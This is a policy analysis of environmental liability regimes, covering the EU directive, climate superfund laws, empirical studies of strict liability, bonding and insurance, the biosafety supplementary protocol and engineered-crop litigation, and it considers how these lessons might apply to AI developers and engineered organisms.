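The operator's obligations can be demanding. In an Italian case, solvents from an industrial site had contaminated 42 million cubic metres of groundwater, and nobody could clean the deep aquifer. The authorities required measures to clean up polluted water elsewhere in the region, and further work to make up for the loss of water supplies in the meantime. For a fire that released pesticides, a French government paper estimated the cost at just over €10,000 under ordinary national law and €4 million under the directive.

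An operator does not pay if the damage came from war, an exceptional natural event or compliance with a compulsory order, or if a third party caused it despite appropriate safety measures. Member states may add two more defences for operators who were not at fault. The permit defence covers emissions that a permit expressly allowed, and the state-of-the-art defence covers activities that were not considered hazardous given the scientific knowledge at the time. If a plant discharges exactly what its permit allows and the river's protected fish still die, the operator pays to restore the river unless the permit defence applies, in which case the public pays. About half of the member states have adopted each defence.

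The directive sets no cap of its own on liability, but a company without assets cannot pay, whatever it owes. Governments are required only to encourage insurance and other financial security, and no EU fund covers what the operator cannot pay. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) found insolvent operators in many countries. After the company running a nickel and zinc mine in Finland failed, the government spent €100 million to protect nearby lakes. The directive does not make parent companies liable, so a corporate group can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

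Czechia, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain have made financial security compulsory, and Ireland has a partial requirement. Elsewhere, coverage varies widely. Most operators in Germany and Austria have some cover, but in Italy only 0.45% bought environmental insurance in 2021. Slovenia's leading insurer considered offering a policy but dropped the idea because too few firms wanted one. Officials rarely enforce the law, so firms have little reason to insure against liability under it.

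Enforcement seems to be rare. Member states reported 1,388 cases of actual or threatened damage between 2007 and 2013, and 599 from then until the end of 2021. Five countries reported none in the whole period. The European Commission treats the decline as a sign that the directive is not very effective, but some of the decline comes from changes in reporting. Hungary's count fell from 563 to 15 partly because its officials began to screen out incidents that did not qualify and reported on only the last few years of the second period.

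Some countries record far more pollution incidents than they report under the directive. Danish municipalities recorded 3,114 incidents of environmental damage in about three years, but Denmark has reported only one case under the directive since 2008. Romania had 1,186 incidents outside the directive over a decade and four under it. Officials may be applying the directive but finding that few incidents qualify. When Finland's environment institute examined 627 incidents in detail, it thought only three could plausibly qualify. The directive's threshold of "significant" damage is high, and some countries have read it as requiring something close to a catastrophe.

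Even when authorities use the directive, they rarely demand the kind of extra restoration that Italy required. The Commission suspects that they lack the expertise, and the work is expensive. Most polluters therefore never have to meet Europe's ambitious standard of repair.

### Charging past emitters by share

All of these laws require a link between a particular polluter and a particular place. That link is missing for climate change because carbon dioxide from one refinery mixes with everyone else's, and nobody can say whose emissions caused a given street to flood.

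In 2024 Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws to charge fossil fuel companies without requiring proof that a particular company caused a particular flood or other damage. New York set a total of $75 billion, payable over 25 years, for projects such as storm drains and stronger power grids. As Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026) explains, a company that extracted or refined fossil fuels would be strictly liable for a share if the state held it responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. A company with 4% of those emissions would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year, and would not have to pay any other company's share.

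On 31 August 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's climate superfund law, ruling that federal law overrides it. She relied on a 2021 decision that rejected New York City's attempt to sue oil companies for climate damage. The state argued that it was only charging for past emissions, not regulating future ones. Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) reports that she thought this made no difference, because Congress had put domestic emissions under exclusive federal control through the Clean Air Act. In her view, charging foreign producers would also intrude on foreign policy.

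A second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, struck down the law on similar grounds on 23 September. Both rulings still stood on 8 November, according to *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026). The challenge to Vermont's law was undecided in mid-October. Legislators are still pursuing or planning bills in Minnesota, Washington and Connecticut, according to *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (Mother Jones, 2026).

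The New York rulings are about which government may impose the charge. Neither judge held that dividing a bill by market share is unfair or unworkable, so Congress could still use this approach, and perhaps states could too in fields that federal law does not occupy.

### What carries over to AI and engineered organisms

The financial parts of environmental law are the easiest to apply to AI and biotechnology because they don't depend on the harm being caused by a chemical. A government could require an AI developer or a laboratory to hold insurance before it starts work. It could tax an industry to create a fund that pays victims quickly and then seeks repayment from whoever was responsible. It could also cap liability on conditions like those for oil spills, so that a developer that hid the theft of its model, or a laboratory that was slow to report an escape, would lose the cap.

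How easily harm can be traced to its source depends on the technology and how it was released. A waste dump stays where it is, and investigators can test the soil and look for old invoices. Engineered organisms may be easier to trace than petrol, because they carry their altered DNA and pass it on. Harm from AI may be easy to trace if it went through the developer's own service, but almost impossible to trace if it came from an open-weight model.

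Charging polluters by their share of emissions suits greenhouse gases because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. This does not hold for AI, where two models with the same number of users could differ enormously in how much they help an attacker. A legislature could raise money for victims by charging developers according to revenue or computing power, but a developer that made its model safer would still pay the same amount. A tax could vary with the results of safety tests, though someone would then have to judge those tests reliably.

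Misuse is also a much bigger concern for AI than for pollution. Most spills come from the operator's own equipment or a contractor's mistake, whereas many of the worst AI scenarios involve someone deliberately using a developer's model to do harm. That person often cannot pay, so the victims will want to claim from the developer, whose liability could depend on the wording of the third-party defence.

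Suppose a paying customer uses a model to attack a hospital. Under a rule worded like Superfund's, the developer could not use the customer's actions as a defense, because the two have a contract. Under a rule worded like the European directive, the developer would avoid liability if it had appropriate safety measures in place. If a thief stole the model and used it for the same attack, the developer would avoid liability even under Superfund's wording if it proved that it took due care and guarded against foreseeable theft. That is close to a negligence rule, except that the burden of proof is on the developer instead of the victim.

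Europe's state-of-the-art defence would raise a similar problem. It excuses operators from paying for risks that science had not recognised, but one of the main arguments for making AI developers strictly liable is that nobody yet understands all the risks. Whether a developer could use the defence would depend largely on how generally a court described the risk. Developers know that models can behave in unexpected ways, but they may have had no warning of the specific behaviour that caused the harm.

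The damage from a self-replicating organism does not depend on the size of the operation that released it. A tanker can spill no more oil than it carries, so a cap based on tonnage makes some sense. But a hundred engineered organisms that doubled every week would number more than 100,000 after ten weeks. A small laboratory could therefore cause as much harm as a large one, and a regulator could not set its insurance by the size of the building. Model weights can spread in a similar way, because anyone who downloads them can make perfect copies at almost no cost. In both cases, the first few hours or days matter far more than they do for a slow leak under a petrol station, which strengthens the argument for penalising late reporting.

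Finally, environmental law largely bases what polluters owe on the cost of repairing the damage. This would work for some AI harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. A public agency could restore the computers, repair the flaw and bill the developer, much as officials do at a contaminated site. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and a self-sustaining organism may be impossible to remove from the wild. The European directive would then require a substitute, such as restoring a habitat elsewhere, which makes sense for damaged wetlands but not when people have died.

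The directive leaves out damage to air quality, partly because polluted air cannot be restored as a river can, so polluters would have to pay compensation instead. None of the three established regimes covers personal injury. An engineered pathogen would mainly harm people's health, so a government that copied any of these laws unchanged would leave out most of the harm.

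## Has strict liability made polluters more careful?

The best field evidence comes from American laws on hazardous waste. The federal Superfund law imposes strict liability in every state, but many smaller contaminated sites do not qualify for the federal programme. Most states passed "mini-Superfund" laws for these sites. Some of these laws made polluters strictly liable, while others required the state to prove negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, so economists could compare spills under the two rules.

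The first comparison seemed to count against strict liability. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, the economists Alberini and Austin (1998; journal version 1999) counted the spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and industrial solvents that each state reported to a federal database from 1987 to 1995. After allowing for the number of factories and mines and the amount of hazardous waste, they found that states with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than states without it.

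The gap in solvent spills disappeared once the analysis accounted for each state's mix of industries. For the other chemicals, much of the gap seemed to come from small plants. In strict-liability states, spills rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 workers, while the number of larger plants usually made no clear difference. For a state with an average mix of plants, the model predicted 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, which were too close to tell apart. But strict-liability states had more plants of both sizes, and with the actual numbers of plants, the model predicted 15.6 spills under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence.

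Even so, strict liability may not have caused the extra spills. Suppose one state has 100 spills a year and its neighbour has 50. The first state adopts strict liability in response, firms become more careful, and spills fall to 80. A comparison of the two states would then show 60% more spills under strict liability, even though the law prevents 20 a year. Economists call such a law endogenous because the problem it is meant to reduce helped bring it about.

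Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found signs of exactly this. States with more past spills and injuries were much more likely to have strict liability the following year. They then estimated the law's effect on the number of people injured in chemical spills, using three methods:

- When they compared states directly, those with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it.
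- When they allowed for each state's permanent characteristics, in effect comparing it with itself before and after a switch, strict liability went with about 40% more injuries.
- When they used past spills, industry, education and politics to predict which states would have strict liability, and related injuries to that prediction instead of to the law itself, strict liability roughly halved injuries.

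The estimated effect moves from double to half depending on the method, so it deserves some suspicion. The last method works only if the factors used to predict the law have no other connection with current injuries. Past spills surely have another connection, since a state whose factories leaked last year probably still has leaky factories. That flaw should make strict liability look worse, so it may not explain the favourable result, but it makes the size of the effect hard to trust. Injuries also varied enormously around an average of 13 per state per year, and the software failed to produce fully corrected margins of error.

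As a check, Alberini and Austin looked only at states that already had strict liability, where injuries fell by about 10% over five years. This is a much smaller improvement, and states that changed their law after unusually bad years might have improved anyway.

In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) concluded that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of releases, although small firms were still associated with more releases in strict-liability states. This is moderate evidence that strict liability reduces releases, probably by less than half. Because Superfund already applied everywhere, the evidence covers only the added effect of a state's own law, and we can't tell from it how many spills there would have been with no strict liability at all.

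### Leaving the risk to smaller companies

Small firms may cause more spills under strict liability because they have fewer assets to lose. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A larger company can sometimes avoid liability by leaving its riskiest work to such a firm.

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. According to Alberini and Austin, federal regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because by then the company was worth $32.

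Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tried to find out how common it was for larger companies to move hazardous work into small firms to avoid liability. They studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to reorganize before anyone sues. If companies were doing this, small firms should have multiplied in the most hazardous industries after liability increased in the early 1970s. Data on new small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980 showed this pattern. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, report that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to this practice.

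That is a large effect to attribute to one cause. The study found that small firms appeared, but it did not observe large companies handing work over to them, and the federal government began regulating workplace safety at about the same time. The spill data offer only partial support. Between 1987 and 1995, as many states adopted strict liability, the share of manufacturing plants with 20 or fewer workers rose only from 67% to 70%. Alberini and Austin suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without increasing in number.

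*Liability and organizational choice* (Brooks 2002) presents evidence that oil companies, by contrast, contracted out less of their risky work after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. A contractor with no assets to lose may be careless, and the company that hired it will still have to pay for part of the damage. This is a reason to make larger companies liable for their contractors.

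Scholars also disagree about how many firms protect their assets in this way. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz argues that the practice is unlikely to become widespread. A company that sells a factory at a fair price receives cash, which victims can still claim unless the company pays it out to shareholders. But Che and Spier describe how large New York taxi fleets in the 1990s divided themselves into companies with two or three taxis each and borrowed against the licences, worth about $275,000 apiece. Pedestrians who won in court often found little left to collect.

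The most convincing study of company structure uses the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v Bestfoods* (1998). The Court decided that a parent company is liable under Superfund as the operator of a subsidiary's site only if it ran the site itself. Courts in some regions had previously held parents liable because they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have controlled it. The ruling gave parents in those regions new protection but changed little where courts already used a narrow test.

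Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants that had the same parent company or used the same chemical. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the newly protected companies' plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste onto the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production to reduce pollution. Output did not measurably change, which suggests the plants were saving money on prevention rather than simply producing more.

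The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as we would expect if liability was the reason, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. However, plants report their own releases, and most of this pollution was routine disposal, such as waste sent to landfill, which may respond to liability differently from accidents. The subsidiaries were strictly liable before and after the ruling, so the study does not compare strict liability with negligence. It is evidence that subsidiaries under strict liability take less care when a rich parent no longer has to pay.

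### Making firms show that they can pay

Texas tried a remedy in 2001, when it passed a law requiring thousands of oil and gas producers to post a bond or other financial security before they could renew their annual licences. The requirement took effect in March 2002. Because the state assigned each firm's renewal month, similar firms came under the rule at different times over the following year. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used these differences in timing to measure the bonds' effects.

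In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each of those years. Small producers also cut their output by about 5% as they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Producers that left the industry had been abandoning about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated, with no solvent owner left to plug them. After the change, this fell by roughly two-thirds, to about 0.025. Boomhower also found that violations of state rules fell by about 23%.

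These two results rest mainly on comparing the years before and after the law, so other changes at the time could be partly responsible. But *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the work, reports that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and barely moved among large ones. A general improvement in drilling would probably have shown up in both groups. Fewer wells leaked, partly because the worst firms left and partly because practices improved. Some of the firms that left, though, may have been good ones with little cash. An operator that no guarantor will back may have to deposit the whole bond itself, and tying up that money can cost 10% a year or more.

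The bonds did not solve the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas has more than 150,000 inactive wells, of which nearly 8,900 have no established owner. One reason is the size of the bonds that states require. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states studied, bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

Underground fuel tanks provide a test of whether insurance makes polluters more careful. Federal rules require tank owners to show that they can pay $1 million to clean up a leak. According to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality, private pollution insurance was unavailable or very expensive when the programme began in the 1980s. Congress therefore let states set up public funds in place of insurance, and almost every state did. Such a fund guarantees that money will be available, but if a leaky tank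 costs its owner no more than a sound one, the owner has little reason to replace it.

Michigan later ended its state fund's coverage and left owners to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates from 14 years of records on individual sites that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years. Insurers charged less for safer tanks, and owners closed or replaced old ones before they failed. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* puts the average clean-up cost at $125,000, so preventing these leaks saved around $400 million.

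The estimate comes from one state, and it depends on separating the effect of insurance from that of federal rules, which were also forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Still, the mechanism is believable, because an insurer can learn a lot about the risk from a tank's age and construction. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work on small firms when other methods do not. Such firms can escape a fine after a leak by going bankrupt, and they often ignore safety rules because the authorities can't inspect everyone.

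In a laboratory experiment reported in *Relative performance of liability rules* (2014), Vera Angelova, Olivier Armantier and colleagues asked participants to play firms that could pay to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and participants spent more on safety under either rule than under no liability. But with no liability they spent far more than the theory predicted, so either rule increased spending by less than expected. Firms spent the same whether or not they could afford the full damage, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Texas.

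People in a laboratory can't avoid liability by setting up a subsidiary or selling a leaking well, and the sums are small. The game also tested only how much care people took, not the effect on activity levels.

### New products, implants and vaccines

Liability might lead firms to design safer products, or to stop selling products that people need. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore looked for both effects among American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They found that research spending rose with expected liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, and fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability was associated with 15% more research spending relative to sales. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over dangerous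 designs. But industries with risky products may need more research regardless of the law, so the 15% figure is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the Texas results.

Medical implants show how lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market. A small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents on the material in each implant. DuPont defended itself successfully but at great expense. Litigation over silicone breast implants was growing at the same time, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

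Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after suppliers became worried about lawsuits (*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, 2022). Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Suppliers' own polymer patenting did not measurably change, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their market. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, and some of the missing implants might have been bad, but safer implants also cannot reach patients if nobody will supply the material.

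In an earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer medical-device patents. Doctors who are likely to be sued have a reason to buy safer devices, so holding the users of a technology liable can increase demand for safer versions of it.

The best-known case of liability driving firms out of a market involved the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which parents claimed had caused permanent brain damage in their children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against the manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

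Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The act created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. It also restricts lawsuits against manufacturers. As with the Superfund taxes, manufacturers pay the same rate however careful they are.

Later research cast strong doubt on the claim that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage. The manufacturers may therefore have been leaving the market over injuries that the vaccine mostly had not caused. Strict liability for real injuries would have cost them much less. The episode is better evidence about uncertain causation and expensive litigation than about the choice between strict liability and negligence, since under either rule the companies would have faced hundreds of trials over what caused a child's illness. It is still a serious warning for makers of any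 product that millions of people use, since some users will blame the product for later problems whether or not it caused them.

### AI companies and small biotechnology firms

Many small biotechnology firms, like the small Texas drillers, have few assets and could do far more damage than they could pay for. Strict liability alone would therefore probably affect them less than it would affect a large drug company. Requiring them to hold financial security would probably make some more careful and drive others out of the industry, possibly including a few of the most innovative.

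The 20% reduction in fuel leaks is a poor guide to how much safer the remaining firms would become. Insurers can look up a tank's age and have records of thousands of leaks. They could check a laboratory's containment equipment, training and past incidents, but would have little experience of how often a new kind of organism escapes or what an escape costs. Private insurance might be as scarce at first as it was for tanks, and a public fund that charged every laboratory the same fee would repeat the states' mistake.

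The richest AI companies are more like the large drillers, whose behaviour barely changed when Texas required bonds. They can already pay for most ordinary accidents, so a modest security requirement would make little difference to them, while strict liability puts substantial assets at risk. Whether they can move the liability elsewhere matters more. Akey and Appel's results suggest that a developer would spend less on prevention if it could put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, or leave it to a small deployer (a business that uses another company's model). The oil companies' response to the *Exxon Valdez* spill suggests that a developer would keep the work in-house if it had to pay either way.

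AI developers may also find themselves in DuPont's position. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model might earn a few thousand dollars from a start-up that builds a medical device on it, then face claims for millions if the device fails and the start-up goes bankrupt. The company would most likely refuse medical customers and keep developing models for everyone else. That would keep good devices from patients as well as bad ones.

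None of this research can predict how liability would affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Alberini and Austin had data on 12,662 acid spills reported by American companies and other organisations over nine years, and their estimate of strict liability's effect still depended on the statistical method. The precautions against spills were also well understood, such as replacing an old tank or plugging a well, whereas AI developers would have to invent many of theirs. Viscusi and Moore's results give some reason to think that moderate liability would encourage them to try. But if a country adopted strict liability for AI and went ten years without a disaster, that alone would not show whether the law had worked.

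## Who pays when engineered crops or organisms spread?

Seed companies have agreed to pay American farmers about $2.4 billion in three settlements over engineered maize and rice. The farmers lost money because buyers refused their grain or paid less for it, and none of the settlements was about harm to wildlife. The only global treaty on liability for engineered organisms makes companies repair damage to nature but leaves farmers' losses from unsaleable crops to national law.

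### The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) governs trade in living modified organisms, which are living organisms genetically altered through modern biotechnology. Its negotiators could not agree on who should pay for damage, so Article 27 committed them to more talks, with a target of four years. The talks began in 2004 and ran past that target. Governments adopted the resulting *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011) in October 2010, and it came into force on 5 March 2018.

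For example, a company might ship herbicide-resistant grass seed to a country that has joined the protocol, where a golf course plants it with a permit. The grass could then cross with a wild relative, spread into a wetland and crowd out rare orchids.

Article 2 defines damage as an adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biological diversity. The effect must be significant, and it must be measurable or observable, using a scientific baseline where one exists. An effect is more likely to count as significant if it will not reverse naturally within a reasonable time, is large, or leaves the ecosystem less useful to people. The permanent loss of the orchids would probably qualify, but a few stray grass plants would not.

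The definition also takes "into account risks to human health", but lawyers disagree about whether this covers illness directly or only illness that follows from damage to nature. Each country can choose either reading, so an engineered pathogen that harmed only people might fall outside the treaty.

Article 3 limits the protocol to organisms that have crossed a border. If a local firm had bred the grass, the protocol would not apply. It covers accidental and illegal crossings, as well as imports from countries that have not joined. For lawful imports it covers damage from "any authorized use", so it may not cover damage caused by a buyer who ignores the permit and plants the seed somewhere else.

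Under Article 5, the operator must tell the authorities about the damage immediately, evaluate it and respond. It must restore the wetland to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. If the authority decides this is impossible, the operator must replace what was lost with other plants or habitat, there or elsewhere. The operator must also act to prevent damage that is sufficiently likely. The authority can do the work itself and charge the operator for it, much as under the EU's environmental directive.

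The operator is anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and national law decides who that is. Under the treaty, possible operators include the developer, permit holder, exporter, importer and carrier, so the seed company could have to pay for the damage to the wetland in one country and the golf course in another. Nuclear treaties avoid this uncertainty by placing all liability on one party, which is called channelling. Under this treaty, governments only have to consider channelling, "where appropriate", if they write new liability laws.

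The operator's duty under Article 5 is strict because nothing in the article makes it depend on carelessness. But Article 6 lets each country excuse operators for natural disasters and war, and add any other exemptions it sees fit. A country could excuse every operator that took reasonable care, which would make the rule close to a negligence standard. Countries may also set time limits and caps, and decide whether to require financial security.

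The treaty, which uses the phrase "domestic law" 18 times, also leaves causation to national law in Article 4. A laboratory could identify the altered gene in the wetland grass fairly easily, but it would be harder to show that the grass killed the orchids when there had also been a drought.

Suppose the grass also pollinates a neighbouring farmer's organic seed crop and makes it worthless. Article 12 requires countries to have adequate civil liability rules for personal or material damage "associated with" the damage to nature. Countries can meet this duty by keeping their existing law, and any new law can use either strict or fault-based liability. If the grass damages the farmer's crop but not the orchids, the protocol does not cover the farmer's loss.

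### What developing countries wanted

Many developing countries had asked for much more. Ethiopia, India, Namibia and others wanted binding international rules on civil liability, while Japan, Brazil and Paraguay wanted only non-binding ones. According to ISAAA AfriCenter, part of an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, several developing countries and allied campaign groups sought a single standard of strict liability, citing treaties on nuclear accidents, space objects and marine pollution. They could also have cited Europe's Lugano Convention of 1993, which would have made operators strictly liable for damage from modified organisms but never came into force.

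Many states also wanted compulsory insurance or an international fund like the one for oil spills. Industry objected that either would raise the price of engineered crops and animals, and the proposal failed.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010) traces the final shape of the treaty to a 2008 compromise in Bonn, under which public authorities would order repairs, a single binding article would deal with civil liability, and non-binding guidelines would supply the details. Governments then dropped the guidelines. Some delegates complained that much of the original substance had gone.

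The developing countries had a good case for common rules. The authority in the country with the wetland can order the seed company to pay even if the company has no office or assets there, but the protocol does not require courts in the company's home country to enforce the order. Compulsory financial security, held where the authority could reach it, would have solved much of this problem.

In a 2021 study for the Convention on Biological Diversity, the law professor Michael Faure concluded that insurers were unlikely to offer liability cover for damage from engineered organisms, because they have too little data on how often it happens or how large it might be. A strict insurance requirement could therefore have kept smaller firms out of the market. Faure thought large companies might instead cover themselves or agree to share one another's losses. Members of a shared pool can pay after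 an accident, so they don't need to set an accurate premium in advance. The shortage of insurance is therefore a weak objection to a pool or an industry-financed fund.

Governments can choose whether to require financial security, and most have not required it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2022 progress report, *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress*, found that 13 of the 44 reporting parties had any financial security measures for damage from modified organisms, and only six had compulsory insurance. More basic measures were common, with 35 parties requiring a response to damage and 38 naming an authority to order it.

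The Supplementary Protocol had 55 parties by September 2025, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *The Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026) reports 173 parties to the Cartagena Protocol in early 2026. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grow a large share of the world's engineered crops, have joined neither. In a formal decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2024), governments noted "with regret" how few countries had ratified it.

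There is no sign that anyone has used the treaty. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Experience in implementing the decisions of the Conference of the Parties* (2024) reviews liability developments since 2018 and mentions no order or claim under the treaty, but only five countries and the EU had submitted information, so it could have missed one. For the 2022 report, nine parties told the secretariat that their courts had recognised damage from modified organisms, but courts can do that under ordinary national law.

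The first review of the treaty's effectiveness was due in 2023. Governments merged it into a later review of the Cartagena Protocol, for which national reports were due in February 2026, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium*.

### The Compact

While governments negotiated rules, BASF, Bayer CropScience, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta wrote their own in a contract called the Compact, which they signed in 2010. A state that alleges one of these companies' organisms has damaged biological diversity can take the company to binding arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The companies expect members to be able to cover their losses.

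The Compact could be better than the protocol for a government with a claim against one of these companies. The defendant is rich and has already agreed to the tribunal, so the government does not have to persuade a foreign court to hear the case. But the companies also chose the Compact's limits. ISAAA AfriCenter explains that it defines compensable damage more narrowly than the protocol, does not explicitly address human health, and restricts members' liability for cross-border movements to cases of misuse. It also does not cover start-ups and universities that have not signed, or farmers' lost sales.

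### When a buyer rejects the harvest

Farmers have had to rely on ordinary tort law, where their main obstacle is the economic loss rule. Under this rule, courts usually refuse to compensate people for financial loss if nothing they own has been physically damaged. Without a limit like this, a single accident that closed a port could lead to claims from every business that used it.

The first test of the rule was StarLink, a maize that Aventis CropScience had engineered to produce an insecticidal protein. American regulators approved it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because they could not rule out allergic reactions. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and export buyers began avoiding American maize. Federal health investigators later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence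 that they were allergic to the protein.

Farmers who had never planted StarLink sued over the fall in prices. A federal court in Illinois, in *In re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002), treated the mixing of StarLink with a farmer's maize as physical damage, whether through pollen in the field or stray grain in a storage elevator. Farmers whose maize was mixed with StarLink could pursue claims including negligence and nuisance (interference with the use of land). Farmers whose maize stayed clean but sold for less could not use this argument to avoid the economic loss rule. The defendants settled with the farmers for $110 million in 2003, before trial.

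In August 2006, American officials announced that traces of Bayer's experimental LibertyLink rice had turned up in the commercial long-grain supply. Bayer had never sold the rice and had stopped field trials years earlier. Japan and the European Union restricted American rice, and prices fell. Federal investigators could not work out how the experimental rice had escaped.

Juries found Bayer negligent anyway. In the first federal trial, in 2009, the jury awarded about $2 million to two Missouri farming operations. An Arkansas jury awarded a group of farmers $48 million in 2010, including $42 million in punitive damages. In 2011, Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to settle with about 11,000 growers. The farmers' losses again came from lower prices and lost exports, but these farmers could show physical damage because the stray rice had mixed with their seed and grain.

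Syngenta's Viptera maize led to the largest payment, though it was the least dangerous of the three. Syngenta began selling it for the 2011 season with full approval from American regulators but without China's approval. In November 2013 China started turning away shipments that contained traces of it, and American farmers, most of whom had not planted Viptera, blamed Syngenta for the lower prices that followed. They argued that a careful company would have waited for China's approval or kept the maize out of the export supply.

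Syngenta replied that it owed other farmers no duty to protect their export sales. The federal judge let the claims go to trial despite the economic loss rule, partly because seed companies and farmers depend on the same closely connected market. In 2017 a Kansas jury found Syngenta negligent and awarded the state's farmers $217.7 million. Syngenta then agreed to a national settlement of $1.51 billion, which a court approved in 2018.

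Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a product can itself be negligent. In the Kansas case, a jury decided that it could, even though the product worked as intended and had its permit. The verdict gives Ramakrishnan only limited support, because the missing precaution was easy to identify. Syngenta knew that China bought American maize but had not approved Viptera. A developer may have no comparable warning about an AI model that misbehaves in a new way.

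Strict liability for physical damage might not have helped the Viptera farmers, who needed a court to recognise lost sales as a loss the company should pay for. Once the court had done so, a negligence claim was enough.

### A neighbour in Western Australia

Steve Marsh, an organic farmer in Western Australia, was less fortunate. In 2010 his neighbour Michael Baxter legally grew herbicide-resistant canola and left the cut crop in rows to dry. Wind carried some of the cut plants onto Marsh's farm, and his certifier withdrew organic status from about 70% of it. Marsh sued for his loss, which the parties agreed was A$85,000. Since Australia had abandoned *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1994, he relied on negligence and nuisance.

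In *Marsh v Baxter* (2014), the trial judge rejected both claims. The canola had not harmed Marsh's land, sheep or crops, and he grew no canola for it to pollinate. Only a few seedlings came up, and he could pull them out. The judge thought that the certifier had misapplied its own standards and that Baxter had harvested his crop in an ordinary way. An appeal court upheld the result by two to one in 2015, and the High Court declined to hear the case. Marsh was ordered to pay about A$800,000 of Baxter's legal costs.

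The ruling is defensible if the certifier made a mistake, since Baxter had no control over the certifier's decisions. But Marsh went without organic status on most of his farm for nearly three years because of a neighbour's crop, and he had no legal way to pass on any of the cost. Few farmers would risk A$800,000 to recover A$85,000, even with a better claim.

### Germany's answer

Under Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, a farmer can claim compensation if a neighbour's engineered crop spreads onto the farm and, as a result, the farmer cannot legally sell the harvest, must label it as genetically modified, or cannot use an otherwise permitted label such as "organic". The neighbour can be liable even if they followed good farming practice. If several neighbours grew the crop and nobody can tell whose pollen caused the loss, they are jointly and severally liable.

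Under separate provisions of the act, an operator that runs a laboratory or carries out a trial release is strictly liable for death, illness or property damage caused by an organism's engineered properties, up to €85 million per event. If a modified organism caused the harm, the court presumes that its engineered properties were responsible unless the operator shows that its other properties probably were. Once a product has marketing approval, ordinary product liability generally applies, but the company that holds the approval cannot avoid liability by arguing that science was unable to detect the defect when it sold the product.

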